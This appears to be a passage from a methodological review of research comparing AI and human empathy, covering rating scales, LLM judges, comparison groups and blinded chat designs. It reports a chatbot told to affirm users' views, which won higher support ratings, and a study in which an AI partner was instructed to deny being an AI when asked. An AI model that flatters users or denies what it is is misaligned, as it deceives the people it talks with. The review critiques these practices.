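The shortest instrument is the *Inclusion of Other in the Self* scale, introduced by Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan in 1992, which uses pictures instead of statements. Respondents see pairs of circles, one for themselves and one for the other person, and pick the pair whose overlap best matches the relationship. Liu and colleagues used six pairs, scored from 1 (least overlap) to 6 (most). Researchers also use the scale with machines. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants completed it after talking to a robot, along with PETS and a written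 closeness questionnaire.

The pictures take a few seconds and avoid arguments about what "empathy" means. But they measure closeness, and people can feel heard without feeling close. When asked for a conversation in which they had or hadn't felt heard, many of the Dutch respondents described a single contact with a service provider. Each person also gives only one answer, so researchers can't check whether answers are consistent across items, as they can with an eight-item scale.

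### How the wording can decide the result

The table sorts example items by what a respondent has to judge.

| Item | Scale | What the respondent judges |
|---|---|---|
| "do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" | 1–7 | The partner's mind |
| "they experienced the same/similar emotions as you" | 0–4 | The partner's mind |
| "The system expressed emotions" | 0–100 | What the partner showed |
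| "dismissed my concerns too easily" | 0–5 | What the partner did |
| "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)" | 1–5 | The respondent's own experience |

Suppose Dana knows that she has been talking to an AI and believes that software feels nothing. She can, without contradicting herself, rate it 1 out of 7 for genuine empathy and 5 out of 5 for making her feel heard. If she rates a kind but distracted volunteer 5 out of 7 and 3 out of 5 on the same questions, the volunteer scores higher on empathy and the AI scores higher on making her feel heard. A newspaper could use the same two conversations to report that people find AI more empathic or less empathic, depending on which question it chose.

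The wording of the questions may partly explain why participants in Liu and colleagues' study rated chatbots lower than humans for genuine empathy but higher for the quality of the conversation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also scored lower on seeing the participant's point of view, and people can believe a chatbot does that without believing it has feelings.

Researchers can directly measure whether people believe that machines have minds. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) includes statements such as "The agent has the ability to experience emotions", rated on a 7-point scale. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) paired PETS with a separate 25-item questionnaire on the mental states people attribute to a robot. If low empathy scores come mainly from people who deny that machines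 have minds, the scores reflect that belief, and better replies will not raise them much.

### Measuring the text instead of the reader

People's ratings of a chatbot's empathy can differ sharply from the empathy expressed in its text. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants used three versions of a chatbot that coached them on physical activity. Some rated the deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathic of the three. When the researchers had an LLM score 237 of the conversations, that version scored lower in expressed empathy, as intended. These participants weren't necessarily wrong, because they were rating their own experience, and a brisk coach may suit someone who wants to be told to exercise.

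People's experience of a reply can also change when the reply hardly does. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot display a short statement of its aims for five seconds before it answered a personal problem. They generated the answers with the same instructions in every condition, but participants saw the chatbot as warmer and more empathic when the statement was about emotional support, a cause that someone coding only the final answers would have missed.

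The easiest way to measure expressed empathy is to count words. A program can count how often a supporter writes "sorry", "understand" or "feel", and it will get the same total every time. But it will count "I understand you want a refund" as empathy and miss the empathy in "Eleven years. And you've been carrying this since Friday on your own?" Word counts can show that one side wrote more or used more emotional vocabulary, but not whether that vocabulary fitted the situation.

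Human coders can judge how well a reply fits what the person said, using a *coding scheme*, a fixed list of questions with rules for answering them. With a widely used scheme called EPITOME, coders rate whether the reply expresses warmth or concern, explores the person's experiences, and communicates an understanding of them. They rate each as none, weak or strong. Another scheme, Lend an Ear, has six questions answered on a 5-point scale, including some about faults such as dismissing the person's emotions, giving unsolicited advice or shifting the focus to oneself.

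Coders usually practise until they agree, and researchers report the agreement. A common measure for ordered scores is *weighted kappa*:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement observed / average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. If two coders' average squared disagreement is 0.8, and pairing their scores at random would give 2.0, then kappa is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

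### LLMs as judges of empathy

Coding thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have an LLM apply the coding scheme. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the study behind Northwestern University's announcement. They took 50 text conversations from each of four collections, 200 in all, in which one party shares a problem and the other offers support. Each collection had its own coding scheme, and the four schemes had 21 questions in total. Three experts, three LLMs and a large group of lay raters answered the questions.

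The three LLMs agreed well with one another, so the main comparison uses only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures are weighted kappas.

| What the raters judged | Experts with each other | LLM with experts | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions (median) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
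| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The medians suggest that the LLM came close to expert level and that lay raters did not. They do not show that the LLM was better than an expert, because the researchers compared experts with each other in pairs but compared the LLM with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any one person's score.

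Agreement was high for things a coder can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and lower where the coder has to infer understanding. The last row, on whether a supporter dismissed someone's emotions, matters most for safety. Experts agreed moderately with each other on this, but the LLM hardly agreed with them at all. Kappa can fall when a behaviour is rare, so the figure may exaggerate the problem, but it still doesn't support letting an LLM look for harmful replies unsupervised.

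Lay raters also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one lay rater saw validation or understanding. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts read this as brushing the problem aside, while one lay rater coded it as validating emotions.

Kumar and colleagues also compared raters' scores with those of the people who had received the replies. One scheme asked raters to predict how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, validated or cared for. On six such questions, the median agreement with the recipients' own ratings was 0.33 for lay raters and 0.11 for experts. The difference may be partly because recipients and lay raters both give high scores. Even so, the experts predicted recipients' feelings badly, which is a reason not to replace lay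 raters with experts or with LLMs that closely imitate them.

Kumar and colleagues list a human supporter for all four collections, so their results do not establish that an LLM scores AI-written replies as accurately as human-written ones. If it scores the style of other LLMs too highly, it will inflate the AI's results relative to the human's, and no reader would notice. Researchers can test for this by having human coders score a sample from each source and checking whether the LLM's scores err in the same direction for both.

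### Three faults in questionnaire scores

Someone who likes their partner may give high marks on every question, including ones about things they never considered. The usual sign is a very strong correlation between ratings of supposedly different qualities. Kumar and colleagues found this among experts too. In the scheme with "understood", "validated", "affirmed", "accepted", "cared for" and "seen", eight of the nine questions had a *variance inflation factor* above 10, which means that answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in each.

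Strong correlations do not prove that liking is responsible, however. Roos and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence that feeling heard is a single experience. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving half the participants replies that are just as warm but get a fact wrong, for instance by telling Dana that seven years is a long time. Scores on a good measure of understanding should then fall further than scores for friendliness. Researchers could also ask participants how readable the chat window was, since the window is the same for everyone. If people who talked to the AI rate it higher, a general good impression has probably raised their other ratings too.

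A *ceiling effect* occurs when many people choose the highest answer and so can't rate anything higher. Feeling Heard scores tend to be high. The Dutch respondents averaged 3.92 out of 5 for their most recent online conversation. Suppose that, on a scale with no upper limit, people would average 4.5 after talking to a human and 5.0 after talking to an AI, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If everyone above 5 has to answer 5, the recorded averages are about 4.3 and 4.6. The gap shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.3, and half of the AI group has the maximum score. The effect size d falls proportionally less, from 0.50 to about 0.45, because the ceiling also narrows the spread of scores. Readers can't detect this from averages alone; they also need the share of people who gave the highest answer. A finer scale, such as a 0–100 slider, doesn't help with people who would push the slider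 to the end.

The hardest fault to notice in a scale is that its items can mean something different when the partner is a machine. Two people could feel equally heard, but one could get a lower total because she thinks software doesn't try to do anything and so disagrees that the partner "tried to see where I was coming from."

Statisticians look for this with tests of *measurement invariance*. They first check whether the items group together in the same way for both sets of people, then whether each item is as closely tied to the underlying feeling in both groups. Finally, they check whether people with the same underlying feeling give the same answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can safely compare the groups' averages only if this last check succeeds.

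*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (PETS), by Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), compared 200 people who answered the scale in Chinese with 200 who had answered it in English. All had watched videos of empathic or purely functional systems. The scale passed each step of testing with little loss of fit, and the two groups rated the empathic systems alike. But the Chinese group rated the functional systems much higher, with medians up to 52 points apart on emotional responsiveness. The tests did not show why. The researchers suggest that Chinese respondents may avoid the lowest answers, that the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of participants, or that people in the two cultures interpret a lack of empathy differently.

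The same procedure would work for people who know they talked to an AI and people who know they talked to a human. When participants are blind, the fault should mostly disappear because they answer every question believing their partner was a person, but it remains for those who guess it was an AI.

### Choosing measures for one study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a trained volunteer or an AI makes people feel more heard. The team recruits 200 people who, like Dana, have had a recent setback that they haven't talked through. It randomly assigns each person to a 15-minute text conversation with either a volunteer or the AI, without saying which.

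The main outcome should be the full Feeling Heard Scale, because it is about a specific conversation, works for strangers and can refer to "the other person", whoever that was. With 100 people in each group, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.4. If it used only the central item and the difference shrank to 0.28, it would need about 200 people in each group for the same chance. The team should name this outcome in advance, because testing five unrelated outcomes and reporting whichever favoured one side would give it about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one difference by luck.

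The four short insensitivity items come next, since a partner can be pleasant on average and still dismiss what mattered most. One overlapping-circles question measures closeness and adds very little to the survey's length. The question about genuine empathy belongs after these, because the word "genuine" may make people wonder whether their partner was artificial. Including it lets readers compare the result with studies that used it. PETS has to be left out because it would reveal whether the partner was artificial, and a separate listening scale is left out because it would mostly repeat the main outcome.

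Two trained coders who don't know whether a volunteer or the AI wrote the replies should code dismissals in the transcripts by hand. An LLM can count questions and pieces of advice, once the coders have checked its counts on 50 conversations with volunteers and 50 with the AI. These counts may help explain a difference in feeling heard, but they shouldn't replace the participants' own answers if the two conflict. The team can send everyone the central item again a week later, when Dana will know whether the advice about her husband was useful.

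## Choosing the people and the models to compare

A finding that AI is more empathic than humans applies only to the people tested and the conditions the researchers set, and choosing different people can change the result. *HEART* (2026) demonstrates this with 300 unfinished text conversations in which someone seeks emotional support, most of them from an older collection written by online workers. The researchers had 16 LLMs and three people, drawn from a pool of 12 online workers and clinicians, write the supporter's next message. LLM judges then compared the messages in pairs.

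The original workers' messages won 11% of their comparisons and GPT-4o's won 49%. The best of the three new human messages won 53%, and GPT-5's won 86%. A team that tested GPT-4o against the original workers would probably have reported that AI is better than people at emotional support, but the same team would have found roughly a tie if it had used the best of the new messages.

Human judges were less impressed by the models than these figures suggest. Across all pairings of a model with a person, they preferred the model's message 47% of the time and the person's 36%, with the rest tied. In 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry or resisted help, leading models that had been ahead of people only drew level. (Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second on the leaderboard.)

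### The usual comparison groups

| Human writers | What a lead for the AI would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers | Its words come across better than those of a willing stranger | Whether people with practice, or a personal connection, would do better |
| Students | It does better than a peer in a similar situation | Whether this holds for other ages and for closer relationships |
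| Trained volunteers | It does better than people who chose this work, at the task in the study | How they do in the setting they trained for, such as a telephone call |
| Clinicians | Its written replies come across better than a professional's | Whether it would diagnose or treat anyone as well |
| Friends or family | It can compete with the people most of us turn to first | Whether it could help someone who has nobody |

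A group's name can mislead readers about the task its members did. Crisis-line volunteers who answer invented descriptions are not doing crisis work. In the study described in Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs ChatGPT, the latter wins* (2025), which had 830 participants, experienced therapists and ChatGPT answered couples-therapy scenarios that the researchers had prepared, so the therapists were not working with actual couples.

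No published study seems to have compared an AI's messages with messages from the recipient's own friends or family. The human partner is usually a stranger, as in the live conversations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants in that study also said whether they would prefer "a human stranger or an AI companion" for a future talk about something emotional, but those who chose the AI may still prefer a friend or relative to either.

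The nearest evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their participants discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks and rated how well they felt understood by the AI and by the people in their lives. They rated the people 0.56 points higher when the AI stayed neutral, and 0.13 points higher when the researchers had told it to agree with the user. In most comparisons with strangers, the AI scores higher. But participants in this study knew whether they were rating the AI or people, and they rated their relationships as a whole, not particular messages.

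A blind comparison with friends or family may be impossible. If Dana's sister writes, "Is this like when Dad lost the shop?", Dana will know who it is, and removing the reference to their father would remove what only a sister can offer. Researchers could still run the comparison openly, with true labels on both messages. This would at least match Dana's choice in everyday life, where she knows whether she is writing to her sister or an AI.

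### Replies to verbal harassment

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked experts, non-experts and AI to write to someone who had received an abusive comment on social media. From 50 real comments, they chose three mild ones, such as "You are an idiot", and three severe ones that wished the recipient dead or urged suicide. The non-experts were 604 online participants, who each imagined that a friend had received one of the six comments and wrote supportive advice. The experts were 216 counsellors, psychologists and psychiatrists with almost 15 years' experience on average, who each answered three comments as if a patient had asked for guidance. Four LLMs from mid-2024 wrote another 2,400 replies.

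A new group of 431 people then imagined that a stranger had sent them one of the comments and that they had reached out for support. Each person read three replies in random order, one from GPT-4o, one from an expert and one from a non-expert, without being told who wrote them. They rated "I feel heard", "I feel listened to" and "I feel understood" from 1 to 7 as a measure of feeling heard. The table gives the averages for this and other measures.

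| Readers' rating (1–7) | GPT-4o | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Feeling able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Taking the reader's perspective | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Encouraging action | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

Readers rated GPT-4o higher on feeling heard than both the experts (d = 0.82) and the non-experts (d = 0.66). A randomly chosen GPT-4o rating would be higher than a randomly chosen expert rating about 72% of the time. The 239 readers who had experienced online harassment gave ratings similar to the whole group's, but they too were responding to an imagined insult.

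The experts did no better than the non-experts on any of these measures, and significantly worse on emotional validation. Bergner and colleagues suggest that professional norms favour understanding and problem-solving over openly validating feelings. They also point out that the replies were brief and the comments had no context. This second explanation seems important because much of a therapist's skill lies in finding out more. One expert wrote, "Let us process together how this comment has made you feel." In therapy this would begin a conversation, but the reader here could not reply.

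The instructions also told non-experts to write as if to a friend and experts as if to a patient, while the readers imagined neither relationship. A professional tone that suits a patient may seem cold to someone who has just "reached out for support". The researchers showed readers only 18 of the experts' 648 replies, three for each comment, chosen as typical in length and empathy scores. The result is good evidence about short written advice from professionals but weak evidence about what they achieve with patients.

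This study also shows how much an LLM judge can enlarge the gap between LLMs and experts. GPT-4o scored all 3,652 replies for perspective-taking, including some it had written, and rated the LLMs 3.2 points higher than the experts. The human readers, who answered different questions about a small selection of the replies, rated GPT-4o 0.7 points higher than the experts.

### Were the humans trying?

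People paid a small fee to comfort an imaginary stranger may not try very hard. If so, these studies could be comparing an AI's normal output with replies that people wrote with little effort.

*Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* tested this objection directly, in a project with 3,740 participants. The task was *cognitive reappraisal*, which means seeing an upsetting situation differently so that it hurts less. Sidik (2026), in *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*, gives the example of a friend who promises a birthday dinner and then forgets. One could suppose that she had a busy week, and that the offer itself shows she cares.

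GPT-4 and people trained for the task reframed the same short descriptions. According to *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary by one of the researchers, independent raters found GPT-4's versions more effective, more novel and more empathic. The researchers then offered people money for better reframings. These people spent longer on the task, but the gap with GPT-4 did not shrink.

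The extra time shows that the money changed what people did. If they had known how to write something better but hadn't bothered, paying them should have narrowed the gap. The experiment therefore makes low effort an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-4's lead. It doesn't test every kind of motivation, since a bonus may make people work harder without making them care about the person as a friend would.

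The project also used real problems. In a live experiment, participants described a bad experience of their own to a person or to GPT-4 and received a reframing. *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations* (Li, Herderich and colleagues), the later version of the paper, specifies that the participants themselves rated the reframings they received. GPT-4 again did better than people did.

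"Skill" is partly a label for whatever explains the gap when effort doesn't. Some of it may be vocabulary. GPT-4 used more complex language, and people who used the same words as GPT-4 got better ratings, although complexity by itself predicted quality only weakly. Some people also had the skill. Sidik reports that about 20% of the human reframings were competitive with GPT-4's.

### What a little practice does to the human side

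People who lack skill in empathic communication might be able to learn it. To see how quickly, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, built a website called Lend an Ear. 968 US adults each used it to hold three text conversations, 2,904 in total, with an LLM playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer. Each conversation lasted about four minutes.

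After each of the first two conversations, people in one group received personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Another group watched two videos, each under a minute long, a third group got both, and a control group got neither. GPT-4o scored every conversation on the six questions of the Lend an Ear coding scheme. It added points for good habits, such as validating feelings, and subtracted points for faults, such as giving unrequested advice.

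| Training | Average gain over the control group, in standard deviations | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

A person improved "reliably" if their gain was larger than measurement noise would explain. Four minutes of chat is a noisy measure of anyone's ability, so the average gain can be large even though only a quarter of individuals improved reliably. The number of words per conversation hardly changed, so people did not improve just by writing more.

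People would probably notice smaller gains than the scores suggest. The coach taught the same six habits that the scoring rewarded, and GPT-4o did the coaching, did the scoring and played the person in trouble. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people to choose the better of two conversations. They picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point and 73% of the time when they differed by five. The AI coach's average gain was about 2.9 points. At that difference, the researchers' fitted curve predicts that people would prefer the coached conversation about 58% of the time, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as about two-thirds.

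Even with this discount, the experiment is evidence that the human baseline isn't fixed, because the same people would make a stronger comparison group at the end of a 20-minute session than at the start. A study that compares an AI with untrained writers measures how people currently write to strangers, not how well they could write with coaching. The experiment doesn't show whether coached people would catch up with an AI, because their gains can't be subtracted from the AI's lead in other studies, which used different scales and judges. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts.

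In the experiment, people's ratings of their own empathy predicted at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o rated 9% of participants that highly. A team that wants strong human writers should therefore ask applicants for a writing sample instead of asking how empathic they are.

### What researchers tell the AI, and how much it writes

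An AI's replies depend on its *prompt*, the instructions it receives with the message. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two versions of a chatbot identical instructions about tone and style, but told one to affirm the user's views and the other to stay impartial. Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation with one version, those who used the affirming version rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54). Changing the prompt alone made a difference as large as AI's average lead over people in the review of 19 effects.

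Telling only one side to be empathic is a problem. In a trial with 300 first-semester students, described by the news site 404 Media, pairs of students could message each other however they wanted, while the researchers told the chatbot to "listen actively and show empathy". In *HEART*, the prompt told the models to acknowledge feelings, while the instructions described for the human writers asked for a natural tone and respect for boundaries. In both cases, any lead for the AI may be partly due to the instruction.

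It is better to give the AI and the people the same explicit request than to leave instructions out. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a "minimally prompted" model, which avoids coaching one side. But companies already train their chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, so a model without instructions isn't neutral, and a person without instructions may think the task is to pass on information.

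Length is easier to control, and the simplest of the several ways researchers have done so is to limit it. An early study compared ChatGPT with newspaper advice columnists, and readers preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were longer. When the researchers repeated the study with ChatGPT held to about the columnists' length, readers still preferred its answers, according to Freethink's *Move over, agony aunt*. *HEART* asked everyone for one to three sentences.

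Bergner and colleagues instead adjusted for length statistically and found that it made no difference. This is less convincing than a limit because they had chosen replies of typical length for each source, and the AI's were longer on average. With few long human replies or short AI ones to compare, the adjustment relies on assumptions about how such replies would have been rated.

Limiting the length of replies also has a drawback, because it changes what the study measures. If chatbots usually write 200 words and people usually write 50, Dana would get replies of those lengths in practice. Researchers can compare replies of equal length to test whether the AI chooses its words better, but they need to keep the natural lengths to learn which reply she would rather receive.

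### The age of the models

Recently published papers may use older models. All 13 results that Howcroft and colleagues pooled came from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The reframing study used a version of GPT-4 that has been out of service since 2025. Bergner and colleagues' 2026 paper used models from mid-2024, and the July 2026 paper in *Emotion* used models about as old.

Tests of newer models suggest that AI's lead over the same human writers would now be larger, or at least no smaller. *HEART* has the most useful evidence because it includes people. GPT-5 did far better there than GPT-4o, but progress was uneven, as Claude 4 Opus won fewer comparisons than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet (49% against 59%).

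Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o because they felt that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined 70 conversations for each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and found little change in empathy, with average scores all between 8.73 and 8.83. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice best left to professionals. Comparing models on empathy scores alone can therefore miss more important differences.

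A ceiling effect may also be hiding progress. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), which simulated support conversations and had no human group, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored close to the maximum on most measures, including empathy, when the person seeking help was cooperative. Apart from *HEART*'s pairings, nearly all of this evidence consists of scores given by AI, and none of it covers the leading models of late 2026. A 2023 finding that people preferred the AI probably still holds for newer models, but a finding that the AI lost or only tied needs a new test before anyone applies it to current systems.

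### A procedure for a fair match

Researchers who compare AI with people on other tasks have already written down much of what is needed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, asks "which humans, under which conditions" and how the researchers made the two sides comparable. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), on tests of language understanding, recommends training and motivating the human side properly and publishing each person's results. For a comparison of replies to people like Dana, the steps could be these:

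1. **Start from the claim.** A team that wants to know whether an AI could cover a helpline's night shift should recruit that helpline's volunteers. If it recruits online workers, its conclusion should be about online workers. It also needs enough writers that one or two don't decide the result.
2. **Write one set of instructions.** Both sides get the same words, for example: "Reply so that she feels understood. Don't invent experiences." The team can add a second AI condition without the request for empathy, to see how much the request contributes.
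3. **Give both sides the same information.** If volunteers can see Dana's age and her earlier messages, these go into the prompt. If the AI gets a page of advice on good listening, the volunteers get it too.
4. **Allow people enough time.** Equal time makes no sense when the AI needs seconds. A pilot can give some writers five minutes and others fifteen, and if the extra ten improve the ratings, five was too short. Writers should also confirm that they had no AI help. Kumar and colleagues excluded 26 people who admitted to using it.
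5. **Set a common range for length,** such as 60 to 120 words, and check that both sides use all of it. If the budget allows, a second condition lets everyone write as much as they like.
6. **Select replies by the same rule.** Choosing the best of three human drafts and the AI's only draft favours the humans. Using every human reply but picking the AI's best does the opposite.
7. **Pay for quality and offer practice.** A bonus deals with the objection about effort. A short coaching session for half the writers, assigned at random, shows how far the result depends on their lack of training.
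8. **Publish the conditions and the replies.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people, their incentives and any differences between the human and AI tests. The AI's exact version, date and full prompt belong beside them. With the human replies on file, another team can test next year's model against the same people, using new raters for both sides.

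## Running a conversation in which participants do not know who answers

Participants can report how a partner's messages felt to receive only if the messages were sent to them, and their opinion of AI would influence their answers if they knew an AI had written the messages. They therefore need to have the conversation themselves without knowing that an AI is answering. This takes more work than comparing written replies, because researchers need a cover story, human partners who are free at the right moment, and a way to hide that an AI can answer a long message in two seconds.

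Researchers have to choose between a scripted exchange and a live conversation. A script is cheaper and easier to control, but the partner never reads what the participant writes, so the exchange lacks most of what people mean by a conversation.

### From recruitment to the last question

For a scripted exchange, researchers first collect answers from a few writers and then recruit participants, who can take part alone at any hour. Six writers can provide answers for hundreds of participants. A live conversation with a human requires a partner who is available at the same time as the participant. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants knew whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The researchers paired 596 people with an AI and 1,069 with each other. In each human pair, one person described an emotional experience and the other listened, and the main analysis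 included only the person who described the experience. A comparison of this kind therefore needs about three recruits for every two ratings.

The consent form describes the topics, the length, the risks and what will happen to the transcript. The partner is harder to describe, because "You will exchange messages with another participant" is false for everyone who gets the AI, while the accurate "Your partner may be a person or an AI" encourages participants to spend the conversation looking for clues. The people who provide the human replies also need a consent form. It should tell writers for a scripted exchange that strangers will read their answers, perhaps under an invented name, and tell live listeners that someone may talk to them about a bereavement.

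Random assignment should happen as late as possible, ideally just before the first message. Researchers lose a live conversation between two people if either one leaves or stops typing, but they lose a conversation with an AI only if the one human participant does. In the study with 1,069 people in human pairs, about 89% of those assigned to an AI remained after the planned exclusions, compared with about 78% of those assigned to describe an experience to a human (415 of roughly 535). If the lost conversations were mostly awkward ones, the remaining human conversations look better than the full set would have. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping everyone in the same queue until two people are free, and only then randomly assigning them to talk to each other or each to an AI. Everyone in the study has then waited for a partner and been available for one. A scripted exchange largely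 avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a second person staying.

In a live conversation, Dana may ask her partner personal questions, such as whether they have ever lost a job. A volunteer can answer truthfully, but an AI meant to pass for a person has to invent a past and stay consistent with it. To avoid comparing true stories with invented ones, a team can tell both kinds of partner to keep the focus on Dana. In a scripted exchange, her questions go unanswered. Either way, the team should record which partner each participant had, because ratings of the same partner may resemble one another.

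In a live conversation, the software can delay each AI reply by roughly the time a person would need to read the message and type an answer, with some random variation. A person who types 40 words a minute needs 90 seconds for a 60-word reply, plus about 10 seconds to read a 40-word message. At 100 seconds a reply, a 15-minute conversation has room for at most nine replies, and fewer once the participant's own typing is counted. The human and the AI also need the same chat window, the same typing indicator and plain text without headings or bullet points. Equal timing removes the AI's real advantage in speed, so the results apply to its wording and not to the service people use at home. In a scripted exchange, all the messages are ready in advance, so the computer can use identical delays for both sources.

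A live conversation can start from almost any topic, including a participant's job. A scripted exchange needs questions that both sides can answer without referring to each other, such as which country they would most like to visit. That rules out emotional support in the usual sense, because a message written in advance can't respond to what a participant describes. Researchers can fix either the duration of a conversation or the number of messages. If the duration is fixed, fast typists receive more replies to judge, while a fixed number of messages keeps slow typists in the study for longer.

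Participants should give the main rating straight after the last message and before any question that mentions AI. In a scripted exchange, a participant might sincerely say that she felt heard by a partner who never read her messages, which makes that answer harder to interpret. Ratings of closeness are easier to interpret there, since people can come to feel close to someone just by reading about them. After the ratings, the researchers ask participants what they believed about their partner, then debrief them by explaining what really happened.

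### Deception and when to end it

Researchers can keep participants blind without lying to them by saying that the partner may be either a person or an AI. Many prefer to say that the partner is a person, which requires an ethics committee to approve the deception. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. The ethics board approved the deception because the risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling people beforehand would have defeated the purpose, and no design without deception was feasible. Participants also received an explanation as soon as the study ended and could delete their data.

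Contrary to the claim that no honest design is feasible, researchers can use the "may be either" wording for a single conversation. This wording makes participants suspicious, and a team could measure how much by giving it to a random half of participants and the alternative wording to the other half.

A live AI creates a further problem because participants can ask whether it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues instructed their AI partner to deny it. Such a denial seems harder to justify than a false sentence in a consent form, which an ethics committee can review in advance, because it goes to someone who has just become worried enough to ask. Researchers could instead end the conversation and debrief anyone who asks seriously, but they would then lose the most suspicious participants.

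Teams also differ in how long they deceive participants. Kleinert and colleagues, who ran a scripted exchange with students in Germany, collected data from 3 March to 12 June 2024 and emailed participants an explanation two weeks later. The first participants could have gone nearly four months without learning the truth. The delay presumably kept them from warning other students, many of whom the team reached through the same student councils, but it also meant that no researcher was present when participants learned of the deception.

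The longer and more personal the conversation, the stronger the case for telling participants at once who answered. After a week of messages, one volunteer in the study by Gressel and colleagues wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Dana might react similarly if she had told her chat partner something she still hadn't told her husband. A researcher who debriefs her immediately can answer her questions and offer to remove her transcript. If the team worries that participants will tell others, it can ask them to keep the secret until a given date, or it can collect all the data within a few days.

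### A scripted exchange from Freiburg

Kleinert and colleagues tested whether people come to feel as close to an AI as to another person. Their 492 participants, all university students aged 18 to 35, completed a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure. Psychologists designed this procedure to create closeness quickly by having two strangers answer the same series of increasingly personal questions.

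The researchers prepared the partners' answers beforehand. For the human answers, 20 students responded to the questions in two laboratory sessions, expecting that someone else in the room would later read what they wrote. The researchers randomly picked three women and three men from this group. They generated the AI answers with PaLM 2, a Google model they accessed through the chatbot Bard in February 2024. They used a one-sentence prompt to instruct it to invent six typical students aged 25, three women and three men, and to answer the questions as each of them. The prompt didn't mention warmth, empathy or openness.

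Each participant in the main experiment first spent 50 seconds in a virtual waiting room during a simulated search for another student of the same gender. They then answered three introductory questions and read their partner's introduction, such as that of "Anna", a 25-year-old law student in Freiburg. These introductions came from the AI in every condition, so that name, age, home and subject were the same whether the later answers came from a human or the AI.

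After a first rating of closeness, the participant answered eight questions. In the *small talk* condition, these were about things like favourite seasons and ice cream flavours. In the *deep talk* condition, they included questions about the participant's most valuable memory and the last time they had cried. After each answer, the partner's answer to the same question appeared and stayed on the screen for at least 25 seconds. In five of the eight rounds, the computer delayed the partner's answer by 3 to 10 seconds, as if the partner were still typing. The experiment was open only between 4 and 9 p.m., which made a live partner more believable.

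The partner never responded to what the participant wrote, so the next screen was the same whatever the answer. Kleinert and colleagues chose questions that needed no follow-up and left out any that might upset participants, because nobody could look after them online. News readers could easily miss the lack of interaction, because Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, writes that half of the participants in the first study were assigned "to chat with a real human", although none of them chatted with anyone.

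The experiments measured closeness by having participants choose among nine pairs of overlapping circles, so the results can't show whether participants found the AI more empathic or felt more heard by it. The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could transfer money to their partner, but 47% transferred the maximum, so they left trust out of the analysis.

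### Study 1: closer to the AI in deep talk only

In their first study, Kleinert and colleagues told all 322 participants that their partner was human. The researchers predicted that human answers would create more closeness than AI answers, and that the difference would be larger in deep talk, since many people regard emotion as uniquely human. The table gives average closeness after the exchange. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the source of the answers had no effect.

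| Questions | Human answers | AI answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
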